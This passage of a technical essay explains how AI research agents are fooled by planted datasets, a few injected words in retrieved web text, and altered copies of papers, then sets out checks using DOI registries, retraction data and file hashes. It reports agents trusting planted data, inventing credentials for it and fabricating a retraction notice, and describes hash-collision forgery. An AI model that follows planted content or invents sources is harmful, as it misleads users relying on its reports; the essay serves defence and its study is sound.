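The low detection rates seem to be the more durable finding. Agents flagged the planted data in 27 of the 450 runs (6%), and in 23 of those they attributed the problem to methodological or reporting errors. An agent recognised that someone had manipulated the data in only four runs. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned these labels, and a researcher who labelled 45 of the runs by hand mostly agreed with it (a Cohen's kappa of 0.802, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the labels are presumably wrong, but too few to bring the detection rate up to a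 reassuring level.

Agents reached false conclusions less often with the critical prompt than with the shortest one. Figures from Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that most of this improvement came after the agents had downloaded the planted data. Among runs in which the agent had downloaded it, about 68% ended in a false conclusion with the shortest prompt, compared with about 35% with the critical prompt. Retrieval fell less, from 90.67% to 76.67%, although Gyevnár and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to it. Detection of the fraud hardly changed, and the agents seem to have set the data aside for ordinary reasons. Sometimes they noted that it had not been peer-reviewed, but more often they judged it too weak or unsuitable for the methods that the prompt asked for. An altered copy of a journal article would pass the peer-review test because it has the journal's name on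 it.

Whether the planted data contradicted or exaggerated the original finding made no measurable difference. Agents reported the false results, with or without a caveat, in 60.44% of runs when the data contradicted the finding and 58.22% when it exaggerated it. Results varied more by topic, with full success ranging from 35.56% for self-driving cars to 68.89% for AI and motivation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the prompts about self-driving cars made the agents more cautious by mentioning mismatched reporting rules, and that the research on motivation is new and its findings are disputed.

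When an agent found both the genuine dataset and the planted one, it sometimes doubted the genuine one. The planted documentation claimed that the original had methodological flaws, and some agents repeated this criticism while accepting the false data. Finding the genuine dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will trust it. The paper doesn't give the number of runs in which this happened.

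Agents also gave the planted data credentials it didn't have. One wrote that a planted dataset was pre-registered, meaning that its makers had filed their plans before collecting the data, although this wasn't in even the false documentation. Another wrote that a peer-reviewed paper citing the original dataset also cited the planted one. The second mistake is more relevant to copies of papers. An altered PDF has the same title, authors and DOI as the original, so an agent would credit it with the original's citations and peer review without inventing anything.

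In a second set of 450 runs, the researchers tested two remedies. The first was a system prompt describing a rigorous, critical scientist, and the second was the same prompt with an audit added. In the audit, the agent looked for papers that cite each dataset, checked download counts and similar signs of use, checked for statistical anomalies, compared the data with related datasets, and considered whether someone might have manipulated it.

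| Outcome | Shortest prompt | With scientist persona | With persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the planted data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
| False results got through, with or without a caveat | 77.33% | 55.33% | 8.67% |
| Agent flagged the planted data | 8.0% | 30.67% | 77.33% |

The attacker fully succeeded in none of the runs with the audit, compared with 16.67% of runs with the persona alone. Of the five checks, the comparison with related datasets best predicted a high-risk rating, followed by the search for anomalies. This is encouraging because it suggests that the agents could already do the checking but didn't unless told to.

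The audit also recommended against a genuine dataset in three cases, which the researchers report as a false alarm rate of 2.0%. This rate is low for an experiment in which every run included a planted dataset. In ordinary use, nearly all datasets are genuine, so the same rate would probably make most alarms false.

### Following a few added words

The summary of the WARP study states that 38 to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the results table, those percentages belong to a different measure. They are the share of reports that named the fictional product or business, counting only the runs in which the added words had reached the system. The table separates the steps:

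| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added words reached the system | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the fictional entity | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, if the words had reached the system | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Co-STORM cited the page every time it received the planted text, because it adds every snippet to its store of evidence without filtering. OmniThink was the most resistant. It splits what it retrieves into pieces and passes on only those most similar to the section it is writing, which often excluded the planted text.

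Thirteen planted words make up about a third of a lengthened snippet, so they are hard to overlook. When the systems received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, the planted text was at most 4% of everything retrieved. Reports still named the fictional entity in 30 to 53% of the runs where the planted text reached the system. This result is more useful for scientific papers, because a research agent often reads long documents in which only a small part could be false.

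The systems repeated some of the added claims more often than others. When the added words reached them, they named a fictional roadside assistance company in 45 to 100% of reports, but a fictional cryptocurrency in no more than 30%. In the test with 460 supplement questions, 46 reports named a compound that does not exist.

Naming a fictional entity in a report is a weaker effect than changing the report's conclusion. In one example, Co-STORM's report on Mexican restaurants in Austin recommended a fictional restaurant alongside several real ones, so most of its advice was still good. The experiment therefore measures contamination of reports, and its percentages are not comparable to the 49.56% from the dataset experiment, which measures a different effect.

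An agent can block this attack by excluding all user-written sites. When the researchers did this with Co-STORM, the average quality score of its reports fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources, and the real loss may be larger for restaurant tips. An agent loses little by ignoring Reddit for most scientific questions.

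### What carries over to an altered paper

Neither experiment changed the text of a scientific paper, and the retrieval rates are the hardest results to apply to that case. In the live tests, the planted pages had almost no competition, whereas an altered copy of the battery paper would compete with the copies at arXiv, the journal and the university repository. A search engine that groups near-identical pages might never show the altered copy. But if the paper is behind a paywall and the altered PDF is the only free copy, an agent that searches for the title could find it nearly every time. The retrieval rate for an altered paper could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to above the 84% in the dataset experiment, depending mostly on what else the agent can open.

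An agent that has opened the altered copy would probably follow it at least as often as the agents followed the planted datasets. Some agents rejected those datasets because they had no peer review and came from unknown accounts, whereas the altered paper bears the names of a real journal and real authors. If the user asks how much longer the coated cells last and the PDF gives 1.8, the agent has little reason to report a different number.

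Prior knowledge could protect an agent in some fields. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that all their topics are social questions without a firm consensus, and that agents may have stronger expectations in medicine or the natural sciences. An agent might well question a claim that a coating makes cells last 13 times as long, but it would have no reason to question a claim of 1.8 times. If other sources report the same quantity, which they won't when a claim appears in only one paper, the altered figure stands out unless the attacker has also planted pages that support it.

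A single altered digit in a paper could be harder to detect than a planted dataset if the agent inspects only the file. The planted datasets contained thousands of values, and the audit often found odd distributions or conflicts with related data. One digit leaves much less to find, but comparing the copy with the paper's authoritative text would expose the change. A new Reddit comment has no such reference text, so a checker can only judge whether the comment is plausible.

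All of these experiments also used a planted source, and nobody knows how many papers have an altered copy in circulation. If one paper in 1,000 had one, and agents retrieved and followed the altered copy about half the time, as in the dataset experiment, one cited paper in 2,000 would mislead them. A report citing 40 papers would then have about a 2% chance of containing at least one such error. In a background survey, that risk is small compared with the agent's ordinary mistakes, so checking all 40 papers would be hard to justify. But if a decision depends on one figure from one paper, checking that single copy is worthwhile even if the true rate is far below one in 1,000.

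## Finding the authoritative record and the current version

The easiest way to deal with a doubtful copy is to replace it with the publisher's or repository's own text. If an agent can find that text for the battery paper, it can read 1.3 there, and any changes to the PDF on the social network no longer matter. Finding the record takes only a few requests per paper, so a builder can automate it for all 40 sources in a report, even if checking each one more closely would be impractical. The same lookup also finds newer versions and retractions, which are probably a more common problem than tampering.

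### From the copy to the official text

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the title, authors, journal, date and any identifier from the copy.
2. Look up the identifier at its registry, without using any link in the copy.
3. Compare the registry's record with the details on the copy.
4. Follow the registry's link to the publisher or repository.
5. Fetch the text there and use it in place of the copy.

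A paper's PDF often contains dozens of DOIs, nearly all of them in the reference list, so a program that picks the wrong one will look up a cited paper. The paper's own DOI is normally on the first page or in the page header. PDFs from arXiv also have a stamp in the margin of the first page with the arXiv number, version and date. The agent should keep the version suffix, because it shows which version the copy is supposed to be.

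| Identifier | Where to look it up | Who keeps the text |
|---|---|---|
| DOI of a journal article | Usually Crossref | The publisher |
| DOI of a repository deposit | Usually DataCite | The repository, though the uploader wrote the description |
| arXiv number | arXiv | arXiv |
| PubMed number | PubMed | The publisher (PubMed has the citation and often the abstract) |

A link can display the correct DOI but lead somewhere else. Orduña-Malea (2025), in *Fake scientific journals are here to stay*, advises readers to click the DOI, confirm that it leads to the right publication, compare the link on the screen with the browser's address bar, and check that Crossref has the DOI. An agent can look up the DOI in the registry directly instead of clicking the link. Fraudulent sites often link to the real journal to seem credible, so a working link to the publisher is no evidence that the page containing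 it is genuine.

With a tool such as Anthropic's, which won't open an address built from a DOI, the builder has to supply the registry lookup separately.

*Why metadata matters for research integrity and how to contribute*, a joint guide from Crossref and DataCite published in April 2026, lists the metadata that matter most for judging integrity, including contributors, dates, versions, retractions, the responsible publisher, the type of record and links to related works. The title and authors are the most useful for deciding whether a copy and a record describe the same paper. The record type can expose a preprint or dataset passed off as a journal article.

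Many differences have ordinary explanations. Authors reword titles between preprint and publication, and an article can appear online in December and in print in January. A DOI may also have a former publisher's prefix, because an article keeps its DOI when the journal moves to another publisher, as Crossref explains in a draft of new rules for its members. If the title and authors are completely different, the DOI belongs to another paper.

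### No identifier, or no access

If the copy has no identifier, the agent can search Crossref, PubMed or arXiv by title and first author. These searches also return near matches, so the agent should compare the full author list and the year before accepting a result. A rewritten preprint with its own record would still pass this check.

Finding no DOI for a source is weak evidence that it is fake, because many reports, theses and older articles never got one. A printed DOI that no agency has registered is more suspicious, because Crossref forbids its members to display unregistered DOIs, but a scanning error or a delay in registration could also explain it. A title search will often show which explanation is right.

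A DOI is useful even when the official text is behind a paywall. According to Open Pharma's *Scholarly records in Crossref*, the landing page for a subscription article has the bibliographic details, abstract and references. If the abstract of the battery paper gives 1.3, the agent has the published figure. If the figure appears only in a table, the agent needs a library login or a reliable free version. Crossref recommends that publishers link an article's record to its preprint, so the article's DOI can lead to the text on arXiv. The agent should then cite the preprint for what it read there, since the article may differ.

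The accepted manuscript in a university repository is another good option. A link from the deposit to the publisher's DOI is a useful sign that the copy is legitimate. In its draft rules, Crossref tells universities that host an accepted manuscript or version of record to display the publisher's DOI and not to register another. The fake Zenodo records that Brzozowski and Chung found had no such link.

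A forger could link a deposited copy to any DOI, but the link still gives the checker a publisher's record to look up. If that record describes the same paper, the paper exists, though the deposited copy may still not be authentic. If the link is missing, the agent can search for the publisher's record by title.

Sometimes the repost is the only full text available. The agent can compare its abstract and references with those on the landing page, but a match is little evidence that a number in the body is authentic, because someone who wanted to change one number would leave the rest alone. The agent's report should therefore mention that the number comes from an unofficial copy.

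### What DOIs and ISSNs can't show

A DOI proves that an organisation registered a record, but not that anyone reviewed the paper. Crossref (2026) describes a DOI as "not a mark of quality or endorsement", and it deliberately keeps membership easy to obtain. Crossref's *ISR part two*, from October 2022, reports 2,322 new members in the previous year and 39 declined applications, 34 of which effectively came from one organisation that Crossref had already expelled. Staff check for problems such as sanctions, earlier expulsions and false statements in the application, but they don't examine an applicant's content or peer review.

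Crossref occasionally expels a member for misconduct. In September 2022 it expelled one that had registered DOIs for journals under the ISSNs of similarly named publications. New rules that Crossref plans to publish in December 2026 would explicitly forbid members to register DOIs for hijacked or cloned journals. That should make expulsions easier, but Crossref still won't intervene in individual cases, and a fake journal's DOIs can work for some time before anyone acts.

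A forger can also put a genuine DOI on a different text. Orduña-Malea reports that cloned journals sometimes reuse DOIs that belong to other publishers. Comparing the metadata exposes this if the title or authors differ, but not if someone has altered the text and left the metadata correct, as in the altered copy of the battery paper. Software that stops once the metadata match would mark that copy as verified, so step 5 is necessary even when all the metadata match.

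The ISSN has a similar limit. Crossref's draft treats two legitimate journals with the same title as distinct if they have different ISSNs and key titles (the unique names the ISSN system gives journals). But a hijacker copies the real journal's ISSN, so looking it up returns the real journal's record. The agent then has to notice that the website it was reading belongs to someone else.

As a partial safeguard, Crossref doesn't let a member register content under a title identical to one another member has already used, unless the earlier member agrees to transfer the title. A small change to the title would presumably get around this. Crossref also admits that it cannot confirm who legally owns a title.

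Following the registry's link protects an agent from most look-alike addresses, because the agent doesn't have to judge whether an address looks right. Orduña-Malea describes one cloned journal that used the name "springer" with the ending .nyc, and another that imitated the journal portal of the Spanish research council CSIC by using a hyphen where the real address has a dot.

A lapsed domain is harder to deal with because the registry's link may lead to the wrong site. If a journal closes and someone buys its old domain, as happened to the *Russian Law Journal*, any DOIs that still point there will take the agent to pages the new owner controls, even though the record is genuine and the publisher registered that address. Registry members must keep their links current, but a defunct journal may have nobody left to do it.

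The agent can compare such a page with the registry's record, since buying the domain doesn't give the buyer permission to edit that record. It can also look for an archived copy of the site, though Orduña-Malea notes that the Internet Archive has no copies of many cloned journals' sites. A journal's presence on a list such as the Retraction Watch Hijacked Journal Checker is a strong reason for suspicion, but an unlisted journal could still be a clone that nobody has reported.

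Orduña-Malea also describes attackers who break into a real journal's administrative system. His examples mostly involve inserted links, stolen data and manipulated peer review, not altered articles. If an attacker did alter an article, the false text would pass all five steps, and the agent would need a copy from before the break-in to detect the change.

Citations in good journals don't show that a source is genuine either. In *Improper Legitimization of Hijacked Journals Through Citations*, Abalkina, Cabanac and colleagues searched articles published in established journals between January 2021 and January 2022 for the names of 12 hijacked journals. Of the 1,421 articles that contained one of the names, 828 cited a paper from the hijacked version.

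### Asking a model whether a journal is real

*Benchmarking AI chatbots* (Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2025) tested whether language models can tell if a journal is genuine, which would make it possible to skip the lookup. The test used 31 hijacked medical journals, 21 already known and 10 newly detected, along with their legitimate counterparts. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Qwen, Perplexity and Claude to give general information about hijacked journals, identify the hijacked websites and verify the legitimate ones.

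The chatbots could explain journal hijacking in general, but none could reliably tell real journals from hijacked ones. Copilot did best but still made mistakes. Hegedűs and colleagues warn that chatbots may inadvertently promote hijacked journals.

These models are now more than a year and a half old, and current ones would probably do better, especially with web search. But a journal's domain can change hands after a model's training ends, and the model can then detect the change only by looking it up. So a builder should require the agent to return the record it found, not just its opinion of the journal.

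### Finding the current version

Once the agent has confirmed that the battery paper exists and found the official text, it needs to work out which version its copy holds and whether there is a newer one. *Preprints and versioning* explains that other preprint servers keep earlier versions, just as arXiv does. The agent can therefore open the version history and compare its copy with the versions listed there.

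The agent should compare the copy with every earlier version before calling it altered. If the copy gives 1.8 and the agent compares it only with the current text, which gives 1.3, it may conclude that someone tampered with the copy, even though the copy may reproduce version 1 exactly.

The agent should also check whether a journal has published the preprint. The preprint's record may link to the article, but someone has to supply that link, so its absence doesn't mean the paper is unpublished. A search by title and first author often finds the article, although it may take more effort if the title has changed.

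Preprints can be withdrawn too. *Supporting discoverability and research integrity with best metadata practices* (Amdekar, 2026) describes a new status field in Crossref's records that can flag a preprint as withdrawn or removed. The field helps only if the server registers its preprints with Crossref and fills in the status. For an arXiv paper, the agent has to check the paper's arXiv page.

An older version is sometimes the right one to cite. If a user asks what the battery researchers first announced, the answer is 1.8, and version 1 is the correct source. For nearly any other question, the report should give 1.3.

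### Corrections and retractions

A saved PDF of a journal article won't show a later correction or retraction, but many publishers put a "Check for updates" badge, called Crossmark, on the first page. Clicking it shows whether the publisher has corrected or retracted the paper. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?* that most readers never click the badge, and that a system that searches for papers and writes answers from them certainly won't.

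Software can get the same information by querying Crossref's records through its API. The API now combines retractions reported by publishers with those from the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref acquired in 2023. According to Crossref's *Retraction Watch* documentation, the database grows every working day and contains many retractions that publishers never reported.

A tool can also miss a retraction that the publisher has marked at Crossref. In *Retracted articles* (2026), a user of the reference manager Zotero described a paper marked this way in December 2025 that Zotero still didn't flag months later. The user suspected that Zotero relied on the Retraction Watch data alone. Whatever the cause, an agent should check both the publisher's Crossref record and the Retraction Watch data. For biomedical papers it can also check PubMed, which MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the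 Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* recommends for any critical article.

A Crossref search for retracted papers can easily return retraction notices instead. A user on Crossref's forum wanted every 2022 retraction with Australian authors, filtered for updates of the type "retraction", and got three results. Crossref replied that this filter finds the notices, not the papers they retract, and that only three notices had an Australian author. To find the papers, the user needed to search for works that have an update. For a single paper, the agent can look up its DOI, check whether the record lists an update, and follow that update to the notice.

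When Crossref announced the combined data, it printed as an example the record of one retraction notice, with an entry from the publisher and another from Retraction Watch. The publisher's entry gives the DOI of the retracted paper, but the Retraction Watch entry gives the DOI of the notice. This is probably a mistake in the announcement, since the same line is missing a quotation mark. A program that relied on the Retraction Watch entry would flag the notice and miss the paper.

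A match in the database could be a retraction, but it could also be a correction, a reinstatement or an expression of concern (a journal's warning that it has doubts about a paper). The agent therefore has to check the type of notice, and ideally read the notice itself, because an error in one figure affects a claim very differently from fabricated data.

The database is less complete for corrections than for retractions. This is a problem for an agent that needs one number from a paper, because a correction may change that number. The publisher's landing page is the best place to look for a correction. If a DOI leads to an error page, the agent shouldn't assume that the paper is in good standing. Publishers sometimes delete retracted papers, although Crossref's draft rules require them to keep a page that explains what happened.

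### How AI tools have handled retracted papers

In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had raised other serious concerns. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that they submitted each article 30 times, and that none of the 6,510 reports ChatGPT produced mentioned the retractions or concerns. ChatGPT rated some retracted papers as high quality. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It also didn't establish whether the model lacked information about the retractions or had it but left it out.

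Thelwall's follow-up, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026), tested three newer models on 161 of the retracted articles, all widely discussed online and retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models had no internet access. They were given each article's title and abstract and asked whether the article had been retracted.

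| Model | Retracted articles it recognised |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 of 161 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 of 161 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 of 161 (12%) |

When the models recognised a retraction, they often explained it wrongly. Gemma 3, for example, attributed the retraction of a famous superconductivity paper to problems with reproducibility and fabricated data, whereas the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. When they missed a retraction, they often wrote that nothing in the supplied text indicated one. They seem to have searched the abstract for a warning without using what they had learned in training.

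When given the full text of thousands of articles that no journal had retracted, the models falsely claimed a retraction only 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. That rate is still too high for their warnings to be useful. If 20 of 10,000 papers are retracted and a model recognises 15% of them, it will find 3 and wrongly flag about 11 others. In one false alarm, the model invented a detailed retraction notice that included accusations of plagiarism.

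The test collection also accidentally included three retracted articles, whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". With the full text, the models got eight of nine answers right. A builder can use this by passing the registry's current title to the model along with the paper, though a warning that the software adds automatically would be safer still.

Tools with web access do better, but not well enough to replace a lookup. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025, using the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether the paper was retracted and why.

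ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers, followed by Claude with 7. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are made for research, didn't get all five right for any paper. SciSpace's topic overviews included 8 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools may search databases that aren't regularly updated with retractions. With so few papers, the ranking means little, and all of these tools have changed since.

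Tay's tests show that AI tools can miss a retraction when they work from an old PDF. He chose a paper whose retraction had attracted little attention, and the deep research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini both found a Retraction Watch post about it. But when he uploaded the paper's PDF and asked for a summary, OpenAI's o3, which could search the web, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no warning, even when the PDF had a large "RETRACTED" stamp across it. Tay recommends that such systems extract the DOI from any uploaded PDF, check whether the paper has been retracted and warn the user if it has.

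### Scoring a report for retracted citations

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a score for how well a research agent handles retractions:

*R* = 1 − *U* / max(1, *C*)

*C* is the number of citations that support a claim in the report. *U* is the number of those citations that refer to retracted work without a warning. If 2 of 40 such citations are to retracted papers without a warning, the score is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. Citing a paper to discuss its retraction, or only as history, doesn't count against the agent.

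Software can check each cited DOI against Crossref and Retraction Watch, but someone still has to judge whether a citation supports a claim and whether the surrounding text gives an adequate warning. Counting only citations that support claims makes it harder to raise the score with irrelevant references, but doesn't fully prevent it. A report with 2 retracted papers among 400 supporting citations still scores 0.995, and a report with no citations scores a perfect 1.

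On ordinary subjects, an agent will score high whether or not it checks for retractions. Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from PubMed or Semantic Scholar would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare. At 2 retracted papers per 1,000 citations, most reports with 40 citations would contain none and score 1. A tester therefore has to ask about subjects with many retracted papers to find out whether an agent avoids them. Stem-cell research would be one choice, since Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Grok used 84 of 93 retracted stem-cell articles in their answers.

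The score also weights every citation equally. A report with one retracted paper among its 40 citations scores 0.975 whether its main conclusion depends on that paper or it cites the paper only as background. An auditor should therefore list the retracted papers next to the score, along with the claims that depend on them. Outdated versions and missed corrections need a separate count, because this formula would not lower the score of a report that cites version 1 of the battery paper for the figure of 1.8.

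## Checking a file against a published hash

An agent that can open the official text of a paper has little need to check another copy. But sometimes an agent has only a file that a user uploaded, or an auditor wants to check the PDF behind a report months later. If the publisher or repository has published a hash of its own file, anyone can check whether the copy is identical to that file without having both.

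### How a hash works

A very simple check on a file is to count the 1s among its bits and record whether the total is odd or even. A second count will reveal a change to one bit, but not a change to two. *Signing data citations enables data verification and citation persistence* (Elliott, Poelen and Fortes, 2023) uses this example to introduce cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which have practically no chance of missing a change.

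SHA-256 splits a file into blocks of 64 bytes and mixes them, in order, into a running value of 256 bits. The final value is the hash, usually written as 64 characters (digits and the letters a to f). The same file gives the same hash on every computer, but replacing 1.3 with 1.8 in the PDF of the battery paper gives a completely different hash, because each block affects every later step.

There are more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share one. Among *n* different files, the probability that any two have the same SHA-256 value by chance is about

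*p* ≈ *n*² / 2²⁵⁷

For a trillion files, this is less than 1 in 10⁵³.

To check a paper, the agent gets the expected hash from a trusted place, computes the hash of its copy with the same function, and compares the two hashes in full. The command is `sha256sum paper.pdf` on Linux and `shasum -a 256 paper.pdf` on a Mac. The hashes will match only if the file is exactly as published, so a program that receives it in encoded form must decode it first.

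If the file's hash matches the published one, the two files are identical, including every number, table and figure, so there is no need to compare the texts. But a match is good evidence of authenticity only if the published hash comes from a trustworthy source. A hash printed beside a download link will reveal a damaged download, but anyone who can replace the file on that page can probably replace the hash too. A match also doesn't show that the version is current. If the published hash belongs to version 1 of the battery paper, a matching file will be the version that gives 1.8.

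### Two PDFs with the same SHA-1 value

Many services still use the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, which some forgers can now defeat. *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, February 2017) presented two PDFs that display different pictures but have the same SHA-1 value. Each file contains both pictures, and a few bytes that differ near the start determine which one appears.

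The attack took more than 9 quintillion SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 110 years on a single graphics processor, according to SHAttered's *We have broken SHA-1 in practice*. That was still about 100,000 times faster than brute force. *CWI, Google announce first collision for Industry Security Standard SHA-1* (2017) reports that Stevens and two co-authors had warned in 2015 that a collision might cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. Computing has become cheaper since.

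MD5 is far weaker. *SHAttered* (Bursztein, Albertini and Markov) reports that one smartphone can produce an MD5 collision in 30 seconds. In 2012, a state-backed group used such a collision to make malicious Windows updates for espionage in the Middle East.

For papers, it matters who made the original file. In a collision attack, the forger makes both files. To alter someone else's published paper and keep its hash, a forger would need a second preimage (a different file with the same hash), and nobody has demonstrated a practical way to find one, even for MD5. So if an honest author deposits the battery paper and the repository publishes its MD5 value, an outsider's altered copy won't match.

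A dishonest depositor could get around this by preparing two PDFs with the same MD5 value, one giving 1.3 and the other 1.8, then depositing the first and circulating the second. The circulated file would pass a check against the repository's hash. The SHAttered team recommends SHA-256 or SHA-3 instead, and a checker should use one of these where possible.

If only a SHA-1 value is available, software by Stevens and Dan Shumow can detect a known type of collision attack in the retrieved file without needing the forger's other file. This makes a SHA-1 match considerably more useful.

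### Which services publish hashes

Journal websites rarely show a hash for an article, so a checker mostly has to rely on repositories and catalogues.

| Service | What has a published hash | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Zenodo | Each deposited file | MD5 |
| PubMed Central | Article files in its open datasets | MD5 |
| arXiv bulk data | Packages that contain many papers | MD5 |
| Fatcat | Individual files, including PDFs of papers | SHA-1 |
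| Software Heritage | Source code | A variant of SHA-1 |
| Crossref and DataCite | Nothing (no dedicated field) | None |

Zenodo is the easiest to use. According to its *Infrastructure* page, it stores two independent MD5 values for each file. One is used to detect changes made from outside the repository software, and the other lets the storage system find and repair corrupted files. Zenodo's *REST API* documentation shows the value that a program receives after uploading a file, along with the file's size. CERN's document server also shows readers an MD5 value. On the record for *CDS Content Policy* (Tarocco and Gonzalez Lopez, 2025), for example, it is directly below the PDF's name.

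A match with the hash on Zenodo shows that a file is the one somebody deposited. The fake papers under the name Elena Vasquez also have correct MD5 values, so a match for one of them would only confirm that the agent has an intact copy of a fake.

PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical articles at the US National Library of Medicine, includes MD5 values in the metadata for each article version. According to the archive's guide, *Accessing PMC Article Datasets Using Amazon Web Services*, when the archive changes an article's content or metadata, it updates the MD5 values but doesn't create a new version number. The archive also changed its distribution service in 2026 and removed the old files in late August, so programs written for the old service need updating.

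Two files labelled version 1 can therefore differ even if nobody has tampered with them. A higher version number doesn't always mean a newer text, because the archive may hold an author's manuscript and the published article as separate versions, numbered in the order it processed them. The archive also deletes withdrawn versions without notice. An auditor who wants to check a file later should save the metadata and the date with it.

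arXiv publishes MD5 values for its bulk downloads, which are packages of about 500 megabytes. One package from January 2000 holds 1,751 papers. It has an MD5 value for the package and another for all its files joined together, but none for a single paper. To check one PDF this way, an agent would have to download the package, verify it and extract the paper. It would be much easier to download the paper from arXiv again.

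Crossref collects metadata, not files. The example record in Crossref's *Accessing full texts* gives the full text's address, format, version and intended use, but no hash. A member once suggested that Crossref records include a hash and the name of the hash function, so that anyone could check whether data had changed since publication.

In *Suggestion for new metadata property*, Blattner (2022) made a similar request to DataCite. Ted Habermann replied that an existing field for alternative identifiers could hold the hash of a single file, but that he wasn't sure how to handle a dataset with several files. DataCite (2026) doesn't list a field for hashes among the changes in the latest version of its metadata format.

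That version does let a record refer to a Software Hash Identifier (SWHID), which is computed from source code. An agent can use a SWHID to get the exact code used for a paper's analysis and rerun it. According to Software Heritage's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID)*, its archive tracks over 50 billion items this way, but the archive is for software, so it won't help with the paper itself.

SWHIDs still use SHA-1, with some protection against collisions. SWHID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that the computation includes the item's type and length as well as its content, and that the software refuses to produce an identifier if it detects a collision. In *Version 2 of SWHID, ISO/IEC 18670:2025?*, Zacchiroli (2026) wrote that he and his colleagues were working on a version that uses SHA-256 but had no timeline.

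Fatcat, the Internet Archive's catalogue of research publications, is the closest thing to a general hash lookup for PDFs of papers. It links preprints, manuscripts and published versions of the same work. Fatcat's *editing quickstart* tells contributors to compute a PDF's SHA-1 hash and search for it before adding the file. A checker can use the same search to find which paper and version an unidentified PDF contains. But users can edit the catalogue, so a match is only as reliable as the person or program that added the entry.

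Some data centres provide stronger hashes. EIDC, a British environmental data centre, computes both MD5 and SHA-256 values when it receives data. An agent is therefore more likely to find a usable hash for a dataset than for a journal article.

### Why a mismatch usually means nothing

Two people who download the battery paper from the same journal on the same day may well get PDFs that look identical but have different hashes, because some publishers mark every download. Franceschi-Bicchierai reports in *Academic Journal Claims it Fingerprints PDFs for ‘Ransomware,’ Not Surveillance* that Elsevier confirmed it does this after Jonny Saunders, a neuroscience PhD student, discovered the marks.

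Elsevier's spokesperson said the marks help identify sources of security threats and are common in academic publishing. Saunders suspected their real purpose was to find out who shares papers. Either way, the publisher can't offer one hash that matches every reader's file.

Ordinary software causes mismatches too. In one test, someone saved a LibreOffice document containing only "Hello world." as a PDF twice, 17 seconds apart. Both files were 7,260 bytes long but differed in the recorded time, an identifier and an internal checksum. A repository that adds a cover page changes the file much more.

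A hash mismatch can be very weak evidence that a copy has been altered. Suppose that 1 copy in 1,000 is altered, and that 90% of authentic copies fail to match because of download marks, re-saving and similar changes. A mismatch then raises the probability that a copy is altered from 0.1% to about 0.11%. An agent that rejected every mismatch would discard 90% of the authentic copies it retrieved.

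A user can sometimes remove the differences. One person took two PDFs of the same paper with different download marks, removed the metadata and rebuilt both files with the program qpdf, using a setting that makes its file identifiers repeatable. The rebuilt files were identical, which suggests that the marks were only in the metadata. The person asked others to check the result. A test of one pair can't show that every publisher's files behave this way. Some publishers also print the reader's institution or the download date on the page, and removing metadata doesn't remove this text.

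Still, the method takes little effort to try. If a checker has a doubtful PDF and one from the publisher, they can clean and rebuild copies of both, then compare the hashes of the rebuilt files. A match shows that the pages are the same. The checker should keep the original files, because rebuilding a PDF destroys any digital signature in it.

A mismatch matters more when the repository sends every reader the same bytes, as Zenodo does. The checker should look at the file size first, since a file that is too short probably comes from an interrupted download. Otherwise, most likely either the agent has a different version or the repository has updated the file.

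Builders should also avoid using the fingerprint that PDF.js, a widely used PDF viewer, provides for each file, because it isn't a hash of the whole file. According to *PDF Fingerprinting*, the viewer normally reads an identifier stored inside the PDF, which is supposed to stay the same when someone edits the file. This helps the annotation service Hypothesis recognise a document after an edit, but it makes the fingerprint useless for detecting edits, because an altered copy of the battery paper would normally keep the original's fingerprint.

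About 5% of the 3,594 PDFs tested for that article had no identifier. For such files, PDF.js computes an MD5 hash from the first 1,024 bytes, so changes after that point don't affect the result.

### Similarity fingerprints

A similarity fingerprint tolerates small differences between files, so it can match two copies whose hashes differ. Many methods start by splitting each text into overlapping sequences of words. A text of 5,000 words has 5,000 − 5 + 1 = 4,996 sequences of five words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences from two texts, their overlap is

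*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

In words, this is the number of sequences that the texts share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two texts together.

Suppose the battery paper has 5,000 words, no five-word sequence occurs twice, and someone changes 1.3 to 1.8 in one place. The change affects at most five of the paper's 4,996 sequences, so the two versions still share at least 4,991. Together they have at most 5,001 different sequences, so the overlap is at least 4,991 / 5,001, or about 0.998.

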